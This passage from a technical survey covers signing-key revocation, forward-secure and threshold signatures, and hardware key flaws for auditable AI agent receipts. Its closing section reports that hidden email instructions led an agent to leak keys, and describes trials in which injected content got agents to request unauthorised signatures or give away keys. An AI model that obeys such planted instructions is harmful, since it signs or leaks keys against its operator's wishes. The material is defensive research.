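Kotzias and colleagues call this a soft revocation. It suits key theft, because programs that existed before the theft are presumably legitimate, but it works badly for mis-issuance, in which an impostor tricks a certifier into issuing a certificate in a company's name. The impostor can sign and timestamp many malicious programs before releasing any, and all of them will remain valid after a later revocation. For mis-issuance, Kotzias and colleagues propose a hard revocation, in which the certifier sets the revocation date to the day it issued the certificate. This invalidates no legitimate signatures, because the impostor never made any.

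The certifier has to know which kind of case it is dealing with, and the certificate holder may lie. Kotzias and colleagues warn that a malware publisher could report a theft that never happened, so that the certifier chooses a soft revocation and the signatures on its earlier malware stay valid. An agent's operator facing a claim over an old payment might instead lie to get the earliest possible revocation date.

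Sello's revocation rule makes the same comparison, using the time at which the public log recorded the receipt. Figuera presents this as new for transparency logs and agent receipts, and it may be, but Windows was already using an outside party's date instead of the signer's a decade earlier. A public log has the advantage that the key's owner can check it for forged receipts. A code-signing timestamp travels inside the signed file, so a publisher may never come across a forgery.

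A timestamp is only as trustworthy as the auditor that issues it. A thief with a timestamping authority's key could give a forgery any date, and according to Kotzias and colleagues, Windows did not check by default whether the authority's certificate had been revoked. In Sello, independent witnesses countersign the state of the log, which makes it harder for someone with only the log's key to rewrite its history.

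Even an accurate timestamp proves only that a signature existed by a certain time. A thief can still sign a forgery and have it stamped with the current date. The timestamping services in the Windows study were free and required no identification.

### Keys that cannot sign for the past

A forward-secure signature protects old records without an outside clock. Anderson (2002), in *Two remarks on public key cryptology*, wrote up the idea from talks given in 1997 and 1998. Bellare and Miner (1999), in *A forward-secure digital signature scheme*, gave it a formal definition and a practical construction. The public key stays the same for years, while the signing key changes at regular intervals, such as every day. At the end of each period j the signer computes

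SK_{j+1} = Update(SK_j)

and destroys SK_j. Each signature includes the number of its period, and verification fails if that number is wrong.

The update has to be easy to perform and infeasible to reverse. One such update squares a number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Starting with 4 and dividing by 77 each time gives 4, 16, 25, 9. Anyone can compute the next number, but recovering the previous one means finding a square root of a remainder, which is easy only for someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11. If the divisor is hundreds of digits long, reversing the update is as hard as factoring the divisor, so the signer has to destroy the factors as well.

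Abdalla and Reyzin (2000), in *A New Forward-Secure Digital Signature Scheme*, set out the exact guarantee as a game in three stages:

1. The attacker obtains signatures on messages of its choice, period after period.
2. In some period b, it breaks in and receives the current key, SK_b.
3. It wins if it can produce a valid signature for an earlier period j < b on a message that the signer did not sign in that period.

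A signature scheme is forward-secure if every feasible attacker who steals the key has only a negligible chance of forging a signature for a period before the break-in. The guarantee does not cover later periods, because the update rule is public and a thief who takes the key for day 10 can compute the key for every later day. Abdalla and Reyzin conclude that the only remedy is to revoke the public key and reject signatures from the break-in onward.

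Speed is no longer a serious objection. Early schemes were much slower than ordinary ones at signing or verifying, but Itkis and Reyzin's scheme matched the speed of one of the most efficient ordinary schemes. In exchange, its keys take longer to generate and update as the number of periods grows, though a signer can do that work in advance.

Forward security requires the owner to destroy its old keys, which is the larger difficulty for accountability. An outside thief cannot recover a destroyed key, but an operator that secretly kept its key for day 1 could backdate receipts at any time. It could also publish that key, blame an intruder, and disown everything it had signed since. Forward security therefore protects an honest operator's history from thieves, but it gives a sceptical accountant much less protection from the operator unless someone else can confirm that the old keys are gone.

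Forward-secure keys would be most useful where there is no outside log, as on the disconnected networks that Sahu's receipts are partly intended for. In Sello, log time already separates old receipts from later forgeries, so these keys would mainly be a backup in case the log failed.

*SiBIR* (Itkis and Reyzin, 2002) uses two devices, a signer and a "home base". The signer can sign on its own but needs the base's help to move to the next period's key. A thief who copies only the signer's key therefore cannot work out later keys.

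### A theft on day 10, found on day 76

Suppose an operator's agents produce 1,000 honest receipts a day, each entered in a public log the day it is signed. A thief copies the signing key at the start of day 10 and adds a few forged receipts to the log over the following weeks. The operator discovers the theft at the start of day 76 and revokes the key at once. By then the log holds 75,000 honest receipts.

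The thief had the key for 66 days, from day 10 to day 75. If the revocation takes effect on day 76, every forgery logged in those 66 days stands. If the operator dates it back to day 10, every forgery falls, and so do 66,000 honest receipts. For any effective revocation date r between day 10 and day 76,

honest receipts rejected = 1,000 × (76 − r),

and the forgeries that survive are those logged from day 10 up to the day before r. If investigators could show only that the intruder was present by day 25, and revoked from then, they would reject 51,000 honest receipts and still accept any forgeries from the first 15 days.

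| Rule applied to the stolen key | Honest receipts rejected | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No log times, everything rejected | 75,000 | None |
| Log times, revoked from day 76 | 0 | All logged on days 10–75 |
| Log times, revoked from day 10 | 66,000 | None |
| Log times and a new key every 30 days, revoked from day 76 | 0 | All logged on days 10–30 |
| Log times and a new key every 30 days, revoked from day 10 | 21,000 | None |

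Every rule that uses log time saves the 9,000 receipts from before the theft. Forward-secure keys that changed daily would save them without a log, but only the earlier revocation date would be safe. Without log times, the thief could keep making receipts dated days 10 to 75 long after the operator had discovered the theft, and a revocation from day 76 would leave them all valid.

As Figuera writes, Sello's rule "bounds the damage" to receipts logged between the compromise and the revocation date. In this example, that period lasts 66 days, and the rule cannot distinguish forged receipts from genuine ones within it. If the thief forged ten, more than 99.9% of the receipts from those days are genuine. That percentage doesn't show that a disputed receipt is probably genuine, because people do not choose which receipts to dispute at random.

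The revocation date also affects who wins a dispute. If the operator's own agent made a ruinous payment on day 50, dating the revocation back to day 10 removes the signed evidence of that payment along with the thief's forgeries. Even if that date is honest, it helps the operator disown the payment. Someone other than the operator should therefore set the date or at least review it, and a rejected receipt should still count if independent bank or merchant records support it.

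Rotating keys shortens the time a stolen key is useful. With a new key every 30 days, the thief's copy stops working after day 30, so the doubtful period falls from 66 days to 21, even though the operator still notices nothing until day 76. The 90-day interval Nelson recommends would have made no difference here, because the first change would have come on day 91. Changing keys much more often means repeatedly registering new public keys and keeping them somewhere both accessible and trusted, which *Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* (2002) describes as difficult.

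Replacing a key helps only if verifiers reject anything logged under the old key after its last day. In Sello, retired keys remain valid for checking old receipts, and a receipt fails because of its date only if the registry lists its key as revoked. If a service added a new key without listing the old one as revoked, the thief's copy would still work. Verifiers also have to use the time a receipt was logged rather than the date in the receipt.

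Rotation does not shorten the time it takes to discover a theft, and it cannot separate honest receipts from forged ones within the 21 days that remain in doubt. The 21-day figure also depends on the thief copying only one key. An intruder who still has access to the operator's systems on day 31 can copy the second key too, which extends the doubtful period to day 60. If the intruder also copies the third key on day 61, the period is back to the full 66 days.

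## What threshold signing guarantees and what it assumes

Rotation limits how long a stolen key is useful, but a thief who copies the key still gets all of it. Threshold signing splits the key into n shares, any t of which can produce a signature. The furniture maker might keep one share on its payment server and another on a computer in its finance office, and give the third to its bank, with any two needed to sign a receipt. A thief who broke into the payment server would get only one share and could not sign a receipt.

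### A secret on a line

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) showed how to split a number into shares so that any t of them recover it and t − 1 reveal nothing about it. When t is 2, the method uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7. The person dealing out the shares picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. Holders 1, 2 and 3 receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16.

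Two points determine a line, so any two holders can find the line's value at zero. Holders 1 and 2 compute 2 × 10 − 13 = 7, and holders 2 and 3 compute 3 × 13 − 2 × 16 = 7.

A single holder learns nothing about the secret. The scheme keeps only remainders after division by a prime number, here 17, so that even the size of a share gives no hint. Holder 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 10. A secret of 7 with a slope of 3 fits, but so does 0 with a slope of 10, or 12 with a slope of 15. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely. For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a curve that takes t points to determine, such as a parabola when t is 3. Real keys are much larger than the numbers in this example, at about 76 digits.

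Shamir suggested splitting the signing key of a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a share of the key on a magnetic card, and a signing machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine is the weak point because an intruder inside it could copy the rebuilt key before it is destroyed.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

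Newer schemes never put the key together. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify one of the best known, FROST. It produces Schnorr signatures, in which a single signer would compute

z = r + c · sk,

where r is a random number used once and c is a hash of the message, the public key and a public value R derived from r. The signature consists of R and z.

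The signing key enters this formula only through multiplication and addition, so the holders can divide up the work. Holders 1 and 2 know that sk = 2s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are their shares. Each holder i computes its own part,

zᵢ = rᵢ + c · λᵢ · sᵢ,

with λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = −1, and the parts add up to z. Suppose c is 4 and the holders' random numbers are 6 and 9. Holder 1 gets 6 + 4 × 2 × 10 = 86, which leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 17. Holder 2 gets 9 − 4 × 13 = −43, which leaves 8. The sum is 9. A single signer with the key 7 and the random number 15 would have computed 15 + 4 × 7 = 43, which also leaves 9. Nobody had to calculate the 7, and the random numbers hid each holder's share from the other.

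The full protocol takes two rounds of messages:

1. A coordinator, which is a program that holds no secrets, chooses at least t holders.
2. Each of them generates its one-time random numbers and sends the coordinator public values derived from them.
3. The coordinator sends every chosen holder the receipt and the complete list of public values.
4. Each holder computes its part of the signature, returns it and deletes its random numbers. Using them twice could expose the key.
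5. The coordinator adds the parts together and checks the result with the group's public key.

In FROST, each holder of a key share uses two random numbers instead of one, and both are tied to the message and the list of participants. This blocks forgeries that worked against earlier threshold versions of Schnorr. The result is an ordinary Schnorr signature, so an accountant checking a receipt would need no new software.

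Holders can get their shares in two ways. A trusted dealer can generate the key, split it and delete the original. If the operator is the dealer, it could keep the original and continue signing alone, and no receipt would show it. With distributed key generation, the holders create their shares jointly, and the whole key never exists in one place. An auditor who takes a share should insist on distributed key generation.

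### Where the guarantee stops

Under the standard definition of forgery, an attacker who controls the coordinator and up to t − 1 holders still cannot feasibly forge a FROST signature, provided the holders received their shares securely (Connolly et al.). An attacker who obtains t shares can calculate the key and sign alone from then on.

Splitting a key does not strengthen the algorithm that uses it. FROST depends on the same mathematical problem as ordinary Schnorr signatures, and anyone who could solve that problem could compute the private key from the public key without stealing any shares. Threshold versions of post-quantum algorithms are at an early stage. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited public submissions in January, and NIST has since listed 60 preview entries, including FROST and three threshold versions of ML-DSA, one of NIST's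 post-quantum signature standards. Full specifications are still to come.

### Which holders signed

An ordinary threshold signature does not show which holders took part. In the example, holders 1 and 2 arrive at the same key, 7, as holders 2 and 3, so the key does not show which pair produced it. *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures* (Micali, Ohta and Reyzin, 2001) warns that a company's senior officers could therefore sign away its assets for their own benefit "with a mathematical guarantee of anonymity".

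In a multi-signature, each holder has its own key pair, and a receipt is valid only with separate signatures from at least t of the n keys. Anyone can see which keys signed. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, give the example of a bank transfer that needs approval from three of five executives. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the signatures identify the three who approved it. Bitcoin's multi-signature transactions work this way.

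Suppose the furniture maker, its bank and an auditor each hold one share of a signing key, any two can sign, and a disputed receipt has a valid threshold signature. The furniture maker can say that the bank and the auditor signed without it, and the signature does not show whether this is true. If the three had separate keys, the receipt would show which two keys were used. The furniture maker could still claim that someone had stolen its key, but the accountant would know which two keys to investigate.

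Separate signatures take up more space and take longer to check, but this hardly matters for receipts. A signature in Ed25519, a common Schnorr-type format, is 64 bytes, so an operator who adds a second signature to each of 1,000 daily receipts would store an extra 64 kilobytes a day.

Adding a list of participants to a threshold-signed receipt does not prove who signed, because the signers can lie. Micali and colleagues point out that in a group of six with a threshold of three, members a, b and c could sign but list d, e and f as the signers. Keeping each holder's part of the signature as evidence also fails if holders collude. Holders 1 and 2, with shares of 10 and 13, can work out that the slope is 3 and holder 3's share is 16, and then impersonate holder 3 perfectly.

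In the scheme by Micali and colleagues, holders of separate keys instead produce one joint signature. It is as short as a single Schnorr signature and provably identifies everyone who signed. Each signer signs the message together with the list of co-signers. Without that list, a clerk collecting the signatures could protect a friend by leaving out the friend's signature whenever enough others had signed. Whoever checks the joint signature can also do more than count signers, for example by requiring either the chief executive or three senior vice-presidents. For an agent's receipts, a useful rule would be to require the operator's signature and that of either the bank or the auditor.

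Some organisations don't want outsiders to know who signs for them. Boneh and Komlo designed a scheme in which the public sees only that enough holders signed, while anyone with a secret tracing key can identify them. In its general form, the holders make an accountable signature, encrypt it, and attach a proof that the encrypted text contains a valid signature. The tracing key decrypts the signature. If a thief uses stolen shares, tracing the forgeries also shows which machines the thief broke into.

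The scheme's accountability depends on whoever holds the tracing key. An operator that held it could refuse to use it or destroy it, and Boneh and Komlo acknowledge that without the key the scheme is no different from an ordinary private one. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) criticises the design for relying on an honest tracer and an honest combiner, the party that assembles the signature, and proposes a decentralised version. For agents, the simplest safeguard would be to give the tracing key to an auditor or split it among several.

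### Refreshing the shares

A patient thief can collect shares one at a time. *Proactive Secret Sharing*, by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, prevents this by having the holders replace their shares at regular intervals without changing the secret. Each holder picks a random line through the origin and privately sends every other holder the line's height at that holder's position. Each holder then adds the heights they receive, plus their own line's height at their own position, to their old share.

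If the random slopes add up to 5, the line in the example changes from 7 + 3x to 7 + 8x. The shares, which are remainders after division by 17, change from 10, 13 and 16 to 15, 6 and 14. Holders 1 and 2 still get the right key, since 2 × 15 − 6 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 7. A thief who took holder 1's old share in January and holder 2's new share in February would compute 2 × 10 − 6 = 14 instead of 7.

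The thief therefore has to take t shares within one period. Herzberg and colleagues note that if a secret has to last five years, refreshing the shares weekly cuts the thief's time from five years to one week. They assume that holders erase their old shares, that someone can remove an intruder once detected, and that fewer than half the holders are compromised in any period. An intruder present during a refresh counts as present in both periods, since it can follow the change from old shares to new.

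Unlike rotation, refreshing does not change the public key, so nobody has to register a new one or distribute it to verifiers. This is especially useful for certificate authorities and log keepers, whose public keys are hard to replace. But refreshing does not help once a thief has taken t shares in the same period. The thief then has the private key itself, which later refreshes do not change, and only revocation can stop its misuse.

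Refreshing also conflicts with accountability. Holders with separate keys cannot refresh them, because a new signing key needs a new public key. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, built the first schemes that offer both, with two levels of protection against false blame. The weaker level ensures only that nobody can blame a holder whose share was never stolen and who never signed the message. A thief who took holder 3's share in January, and those of holders 1 and 2 in March, might still be able to forge a signature that blames holders 1 and 3. The stronger level rules this out, because the thief must have had all the blamed holders' shares in the same period.

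Their most practical schemes reach only the weaker level. A simpler construction reaches the stronger level by giving each possible set of signers its own jointly held key, and it works well for small groups. With three holders and a threshold of two, there are only three such sets, so an operator could use this construction for receipts.

### How much a threshold of two out of three helps

The probabilities in this calculation are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each share during a year, and the three thefts are independent. With p = 0.05, the chance that the thief gets at least two shares is

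3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725,

or 0.725%. A single key with the same 5% risk would be about seven times as likely to fall.

Now add a 2% chance of one event that exposes all the shares at once. The total becomes

1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.00725) ≈ 0.027,

or about 2.7%, and most of that comes from the shared event. A single key facing both risks would fall with a probability of 6.9%, so splitting it now reduces the risk by a factor of only about 2.5.

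The table compares other arrangements. Its last column shows the probability that too few shares remain to sign, if each share has an independent 5% chance of being lost.

| Arrangement | Thief can forge, independent thefts only | Thief can forge, with the shared event | Signing stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 6.9% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.725% | 2.7% | 0.725% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% | 14.3% |
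| 3-of-5 | 0.116% | 2.1% | 0.116% |

Neither adding holders nor refreshing weekly can bring the third column below 2%. If thefts are spread evenly over the year and each refresh shuts out the thief, weekly refreshing cuts the independent risk for 2-of-3 from 0.725% to about 0.015%, but the total is still 2.0%. An operator that has already split its key would gain more by reducing the shared risk.

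Splitting a key can reduce security. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019) warns that more shares give an attacker more targets and that a higher threshold does not automatically improve security. A single key in a well-guarded HSM with a 0.5% yearly risk of compromise would be safer than three shares on ordinary servers with a 5% yearly risk each.

### What has to be separate

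The shared event could be an intrusion into a cloud account that hosts all three machines, or the theft of their administrator's password. Brandão and colleagues suggest varying the operating systems and suppliers. The holders also need correct signing software, because a flaw in a program they all use could expose every share, and researchers have found such flaws.

The shares also have to be held by people who answer to different organisations. In this section's opening example, the furniture maker has two of the three shares, which is enough to sign whatever it likes. The threshold protects the furniture maker from a thief who breaks into one machine, but it doesn't protect the timber merchant from the furniture maker. If the furniture maker, the bank and an auditor each held one share, the furniture maker would need the bank or the auditor to agree before it could sign a false receipt.

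Requiring several holders to agree gives little protection if they sign automatically. Suppose a fraudster manipulates the agent with a false invoice, and the coordinator sends the resulting receipt to three holders whose software signs anything in the right format. They will produce a valid signature even though no one has stolen a share. Connolly and colleagues recommend that holders check what they sign, so that they do not become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". The holders also need to use different information for their checks. If they all rely on the agent's description of the invoice, they will all make the same mistake. A holder that compares the invoice with the original timber order might catch it.

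### When holders are missing

A group can keep signing after losing up to n − t shares. With 2-of-3, it can lose one. If it loses two, nobody can sign with that key again, and the operator has to register a new one. Requiring all three holders makes theft much harder, but in the table it raises the chance that signing stops from 0.725% to 14.3%. Shamir suggested setting n = 2t − 1, as in 2-of-3 or 3-of-5, so the group can survive the loss of t − 1 shares and the theft of another t − 1.

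A holder can also disrupt signing on purpose. In FROST, every holder the coordinator selects must complete the protocol correctly, so one holder can spoil an attempt by refusing to answer or by sending a false value. The coordinator can identify who sent a false value and try again with other holders, but this takes time. Payments stop in the meantime if the agent must wait for a signed receipt before paying, and if it doesn't wait, some payments may go unrecorded.

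An operator may also want a receipt to remain unsigned. If every signature requires the furniture maker's share, the furniture maker can keep an embarrassing payment off the record by not responding. With a 2-of-3 threshold and three independent holders, the bank and the auditor could sign the receipt without the furniture maker, but only if one of them had learned of the payment from another source.

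## Laboratory tests of key-holding hardware and of agents allowed to sign

The risk figures for threshold signing assumed that a thief has some chance of stealing each share. That chance depends mostly on where the holder keeps the share, or the whole key if it isn't split. Any program that can read a server's files can copy a key stored in them. An HSM, or a smaller security chip in a card or computer, is designed never to release the key, but researchers have recovered keys from several kinds of certified device, in some cases without touching the hardware.

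An attacker who cannot copy a key may still get the device that holds it to sign. That risk grows when an operator lets an AI agent request signatures, because outsiders can influence what the agent asks for.

### Keys that anyone could calculate

*ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) reported a flaw in software that the chipmaker Infineon supplied with its security chips to generate keys for RSA, a widely used signature algorithm. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can factor that product can calculate the private key. Factoring is normally infeasible, but Infineon's software chose primes with a structure that made it practical at common key lengths.

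To break a key, an attacker needed only the public key and computing time, which at 2017 cloud prices cost at most $76 for a 1,024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. The flaw affected smart cards, authentication tokens and Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the security chips in many computers. Some had certificates under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware, and under Common Criteria, an international evaluation scheme, at the demanding level EAL 5+. Nemec and colleagues confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be a hundred or a thousand times higher.

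Estonia had to act quickly because residents use their identity cards to sign documents and to log in to nearly 5,000 public and private services. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), 800,000 Estonian cards had the flaw, out of at least a billion affected chips worldwide. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) puts the number of cards at 760,000. Another article titled *ROCA* (2017) reports that Estonia blocked the cards on 3 November and that officials had found no evidence of identity theft.

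Cardholders could renew their certificates from any computer with a card reader and an internet connection. Estonia also suspended the old certificates, whereas other countries revoked theirs. The authority concluded that the damage would have been much worse if the cards had not already contained software for other algorithms. An operator could prepare in the same way by ensuring that its devices support a second algorithm and that it can register new public keys remotely.

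Estonia got its warning from the researchers, not from the manufacturer or through official channels. The researchers had told Infineon in February 2017, eight months before they published. An operator that waits for its supplier to report a problem may therefore keep signing with a weak key for months.

As with a weakness in the algorithm itself, there is no theft to detect or date. Accountability schemes also publish the public keys an attacker would need. Even a log time from before the flaw was announced is not conclusive, since somebody may have found it earlier and kept quiet. But vulnerable keys are easy to recognise from the public half, so a certifier could test every key before vouching for it. Updating the chip's software does not repair weak keys it has already generated, so the owner has to replace them.

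### Flaws in HSMs and security keys

Research at Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, showed that a full-sized HSM could also be compromised without physical access. *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) reports the company's discovery of 14 vulnerabilities in one model. CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019) identifies it as Gemalto's SafeNet ProtectServer, certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 3. An attacker who could send commands from the computer attached to the HSM could extract every secret in it and install a backdoor that a later update would not remove.

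Ledger had reported the flaws in the summer of 2018, and the manufacturer issued a patch a few months later, before Ledger published its findings. An operator that installed the patch late would still have reason to replace its keys, and perhaps the HSM too. CERT-EU concluded that certification does not guarantee security. Ledger's chief security officer said in *A Note on Recent Research on HSM Security* (2019) that the findings did not call HSMs themselves into question.

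In 2024, the security firm NinjaLab found another flaw in Infineon's software library. The flaw, called EUCLEAK, is in the implementation of the signature algorithm ECDSA and had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. An attacker with expensive equipment and considerable skill could recover the private key after a few minutes with the device. NinjaLab demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small authentication device made by Yubico. According to NinjaLab, the flaw affects every Infineon security chip that runs the library.

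Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) lists as affected YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than 5.7 and the YubiHSM 2, a small HSM, with firmware older than 2.4.0. To attack the HSM, a thief would need both the device and a credential that allowed signing with the targeted key. Yubico rated the problem moderate. It does not allow firmware updates on YubiKeys and did not start a replacement programme, so owners of older devices had to guard them, buy new ones or switch to RSA or Ed25519 signing keys.

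Yubico's devices can sign a statement that a key was created inside the hardware. An auditor might ask for this statement because it suggests that no copies of the key exist elsewhere. If the device signs it with a key vulnerable to EUCLEAK, a thief who recovers that key can issue the same statement about a key made on an ordinary computer. An operator could do the same to hide a spare copy of its own signing key, since it has the device.

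ROCA and EUCLEAK are separate flaws in one supplier's software, which many other companies built into their products. ROCA affected TPMs in computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu. If three holders of a threshold key had each bought a different brand, their computers could still have had the same flaw, and thefts of their key shares would not have been independent. To keep their risks separate, holders need to know who supplied the cryptographic software in each device, as well as its brand.

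The programs that coordinate threshold signing are another possible shared weakness. Ledger argued in 2019 that multi-party computation, which includes threshold signing, was "simply not ready" to protect keys adequately. Ledger had an interest in making this argument because it sells hardware, and the FROST specification was published five years later. But Ledger's advice not to rely on a single layer of protection still makes sense. If each holder also keeps their share in hardware, a thief has to defeat both protections, though only if the device can do its part of the threshold calculation without releasing the share.

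In a more recent test, penetration testers found a way into Entrust's nShield Connect XC, a network appliance with an HSM inside it, and told Entrust before the results became public. According to Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025), the method required physical access, and the testers reached the appliance but not the HSM or its keys. Entrust issued a software update and knew of no customers attacked this way.

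### Chips that vouch for the software they run

Some designs use hardware to show which program ran, as well as to protect a key. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including its operating system. The chip can sign an attestation report, a statement of what it is running:

report = Sign(sk_chip, [H(program), state of the machine]).

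Here sk_chip is the attestation key, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes as derived from a secret held in the machine. A certificate from the chipmaker shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip, so the chipmaker serves as an auditor.

AI accountability schemes have begun to rely on these reports. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes one for AI systems that help assess grant applications, and acknowledges that the evidence is only as good as the TEE and the chipmaker's attestation system. Nelson's delegation protocol would use protected hardware to stop an agent program from ignoring the result of a permission check. Anyone who steals an attestation key can sign a false report that the approved program was running.

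In autumn 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two attacks that obtain such keys from servers. The earlier one, WireTap, worked on an older generation of Intel servers. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that it needed physical access and less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment. The attack took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

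Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the work to current servers at about the same cost, although earlier research had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks showed as fully up to date. They also used an attestation from a different computer to pass a check by the chipmaker NVIDIA while running work on its processors without TEE protection. On AMD servers, they recovered a signing key that standard cryptographic software was using inside the protected area. An operator that runs its receipt signer in a TEE could lose its signing key in the same way.

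Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three affected generations of Xeon server processors and repeats that the technology is not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD takes the same position and says it plans no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix its existing processors with an update.

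That position is reasonable for a company renting servers from a large cloud provider it trusts. It is much less reassuring when the report is meant to check on the operator, who may own the server and be able to open it at any time. If the software company that runs the furniture maker's agent kept the machine in its own office, it could use a stolen attestation key to claim that the agent had followed its permissions.

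Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from machines in known, secure places. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it is responsible for. Both remedies require the verifier to trust another party's word, and usually its signature. If that party is the operator, the verifier gains little extra assurance.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using only software, without physical access. They needed full control of the host computer, but these processors are supposed to resist attackers who have that control.

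AMD had designed the attestation keys so that a flaw in old firmware, the chip's built-in software, would not endanger newer versions. In simplified form, the chip starts with a root secret s and hashes it repeatedly. Firmware version v, numbered from 0 to 255, gets

s_v = H(H(…H(s)…)), with 255 − v hashes.

Firmware version 10 gets a secret that has been hashed 245 times, and version 11 gets one that has been hashed 244 times. Anyone with version 11's secret can hash it once more to get version 10's, but nobody can feasibly reverse the hash to get version 11's secret from version 10's. Anyone with the root secret can calculate the key for every version, so they can sign a false report that a machine runs the latest firmware.

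Shen and Qin told AMD about the two weaknesses they had combined. AMD published a security brief on the first in May 2026. It replied that the second needed no action because an attacker would have to exploit the first beforehand, and the first relied on a previously disclosed flaw. AMD's reply does not help verifiers recognise the false reports. The safest response is to stop accepting reports from Milan chips as proof of anything their operators might want to fake.

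TPMs can sign attestations too. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a 2026 flaw in the industry's shared reference code for TPMs. The flaw could let someone with high-level access to a computer falsify its TPM's attestation keys. AMD rated it high in severity and recommended firmware updates.

| Finding | Device | Physical access needed? | What the attacker gets | Repair |
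|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA, Nemec and colleagues | Cards, tokens and TPMs with Infineon's software | No, the public key is enough | Private RSA key | Software update or new device, and new keys |
| HSM study, Ledger | SafeNet ProtectServer HSM | No, but the attacker must reach the attached computer | All secrets in the HSM | Patch, which does not remove an existing backdoor |
| EUCLEAK, NinjaLab | YubiKey 5, YubiHSM 2, other Infineon chips | Yes, for a few minutes | Private ECDSA key | Newer device or another algorithm |
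| nShield test, Entrust | Network HSM appliance | Yes | The outer appliance, but no keys | Software update |
| TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues | Current Intel and AMD servers | Yes | Attestation keys, and signing keys in use | None for existing chips, so verifiers must check where the machine is |
| Root secret, Shen and Qin | AMD EPYC Milan servers | No, but the attacker must control the host | Attestation keys for all firmware versions | AMD plans nothing further for the second weakness |
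| TPM code, AMD | TPMs based on the shared code | No, but the attacker needs high-level access | Ability to falsify attestation keys | Firmware update |

These findings do not show how often attackers steal keys from hardware in practice. Researchers choose products they expect to learn from and seldom publish their failures. They also reported most of the flaws to the manufacturers before anyone was known to have exploited them.

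### An agent with access to a protected key

Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, tested what happens when an AI agent can request signatures from a device that is sound and whose key nobody can copy.

They cite a recent incident as a reason to keep keys away from agents. By their account, early in 2026 OpenClaw, a widely used program for running AI agents, lost private keys in under five minutes after an agent received an email with hidden instructions. The account is second-hand, and one of the two sources they cite is a news report about malware that steals OpenClaw sessions. That would be a different kind of attack, though a key in an ordinary file is exposed to both.

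Moving the key into hardware prevents the agent from reading it, but the device still signs whatever arrives through a valid session, including a request prompted by a false invoice. Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which an attacker gets a program to use its real authority on the attacker's behalf.

Sambrook and Sovio, who work at Huawei's hardware security laboratory in Helsinki, put four sets of checks in front of the device:

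1. Only registered agents can open a session.
2. Each session is short-lived and records the user's original request before the agent reads anything from outside.
3. Fixed rules limit which tools the agent can use and how many signatures it can request. If the operator has approved a document in advance, the rules also compare the requested document with it.
4. An AI filter judges whether the request matches what the user originally asked for.

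If the operator has approved nothing in advance, or the session has taken in outside content, a person must confirm the request before the device signs.

The comparison in step 3 uses a hash. Before the agent starts work, the operator registers the hash h of the approved document. The device later signs a document m only if

H(m) = h.

The agent cannot change h, so a fraudster who persuades it to submit a different document gets a refusal.

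### What the 144 trials measured

The main experiment combined three tasks with four attacker goals, such as getting a signature on the wrong contract. Each combination ran four times on each of three AI models, for a total of 144 trials. Without the extra checks, 26 attacks (18.1%) succeeded. With all the checks in place and the right document approved in advance, none succeeded. Sambrook and Sovio put the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for that success rate at 2.6%.

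The 18.1% figure combines two kinds of attack. In 108 of the trials, the attacker wanted an unauthorised signature and got one 18 times, even though the agent had to sign through the keystore. In the other 36, the attacker wanted the key itself, which the unprotected agent kept in an ordinary file and gave away eight times. Keeping the key in the keystore was enough to stop the key thefts, but stopping the unauthorised signatures also required the additional checks.

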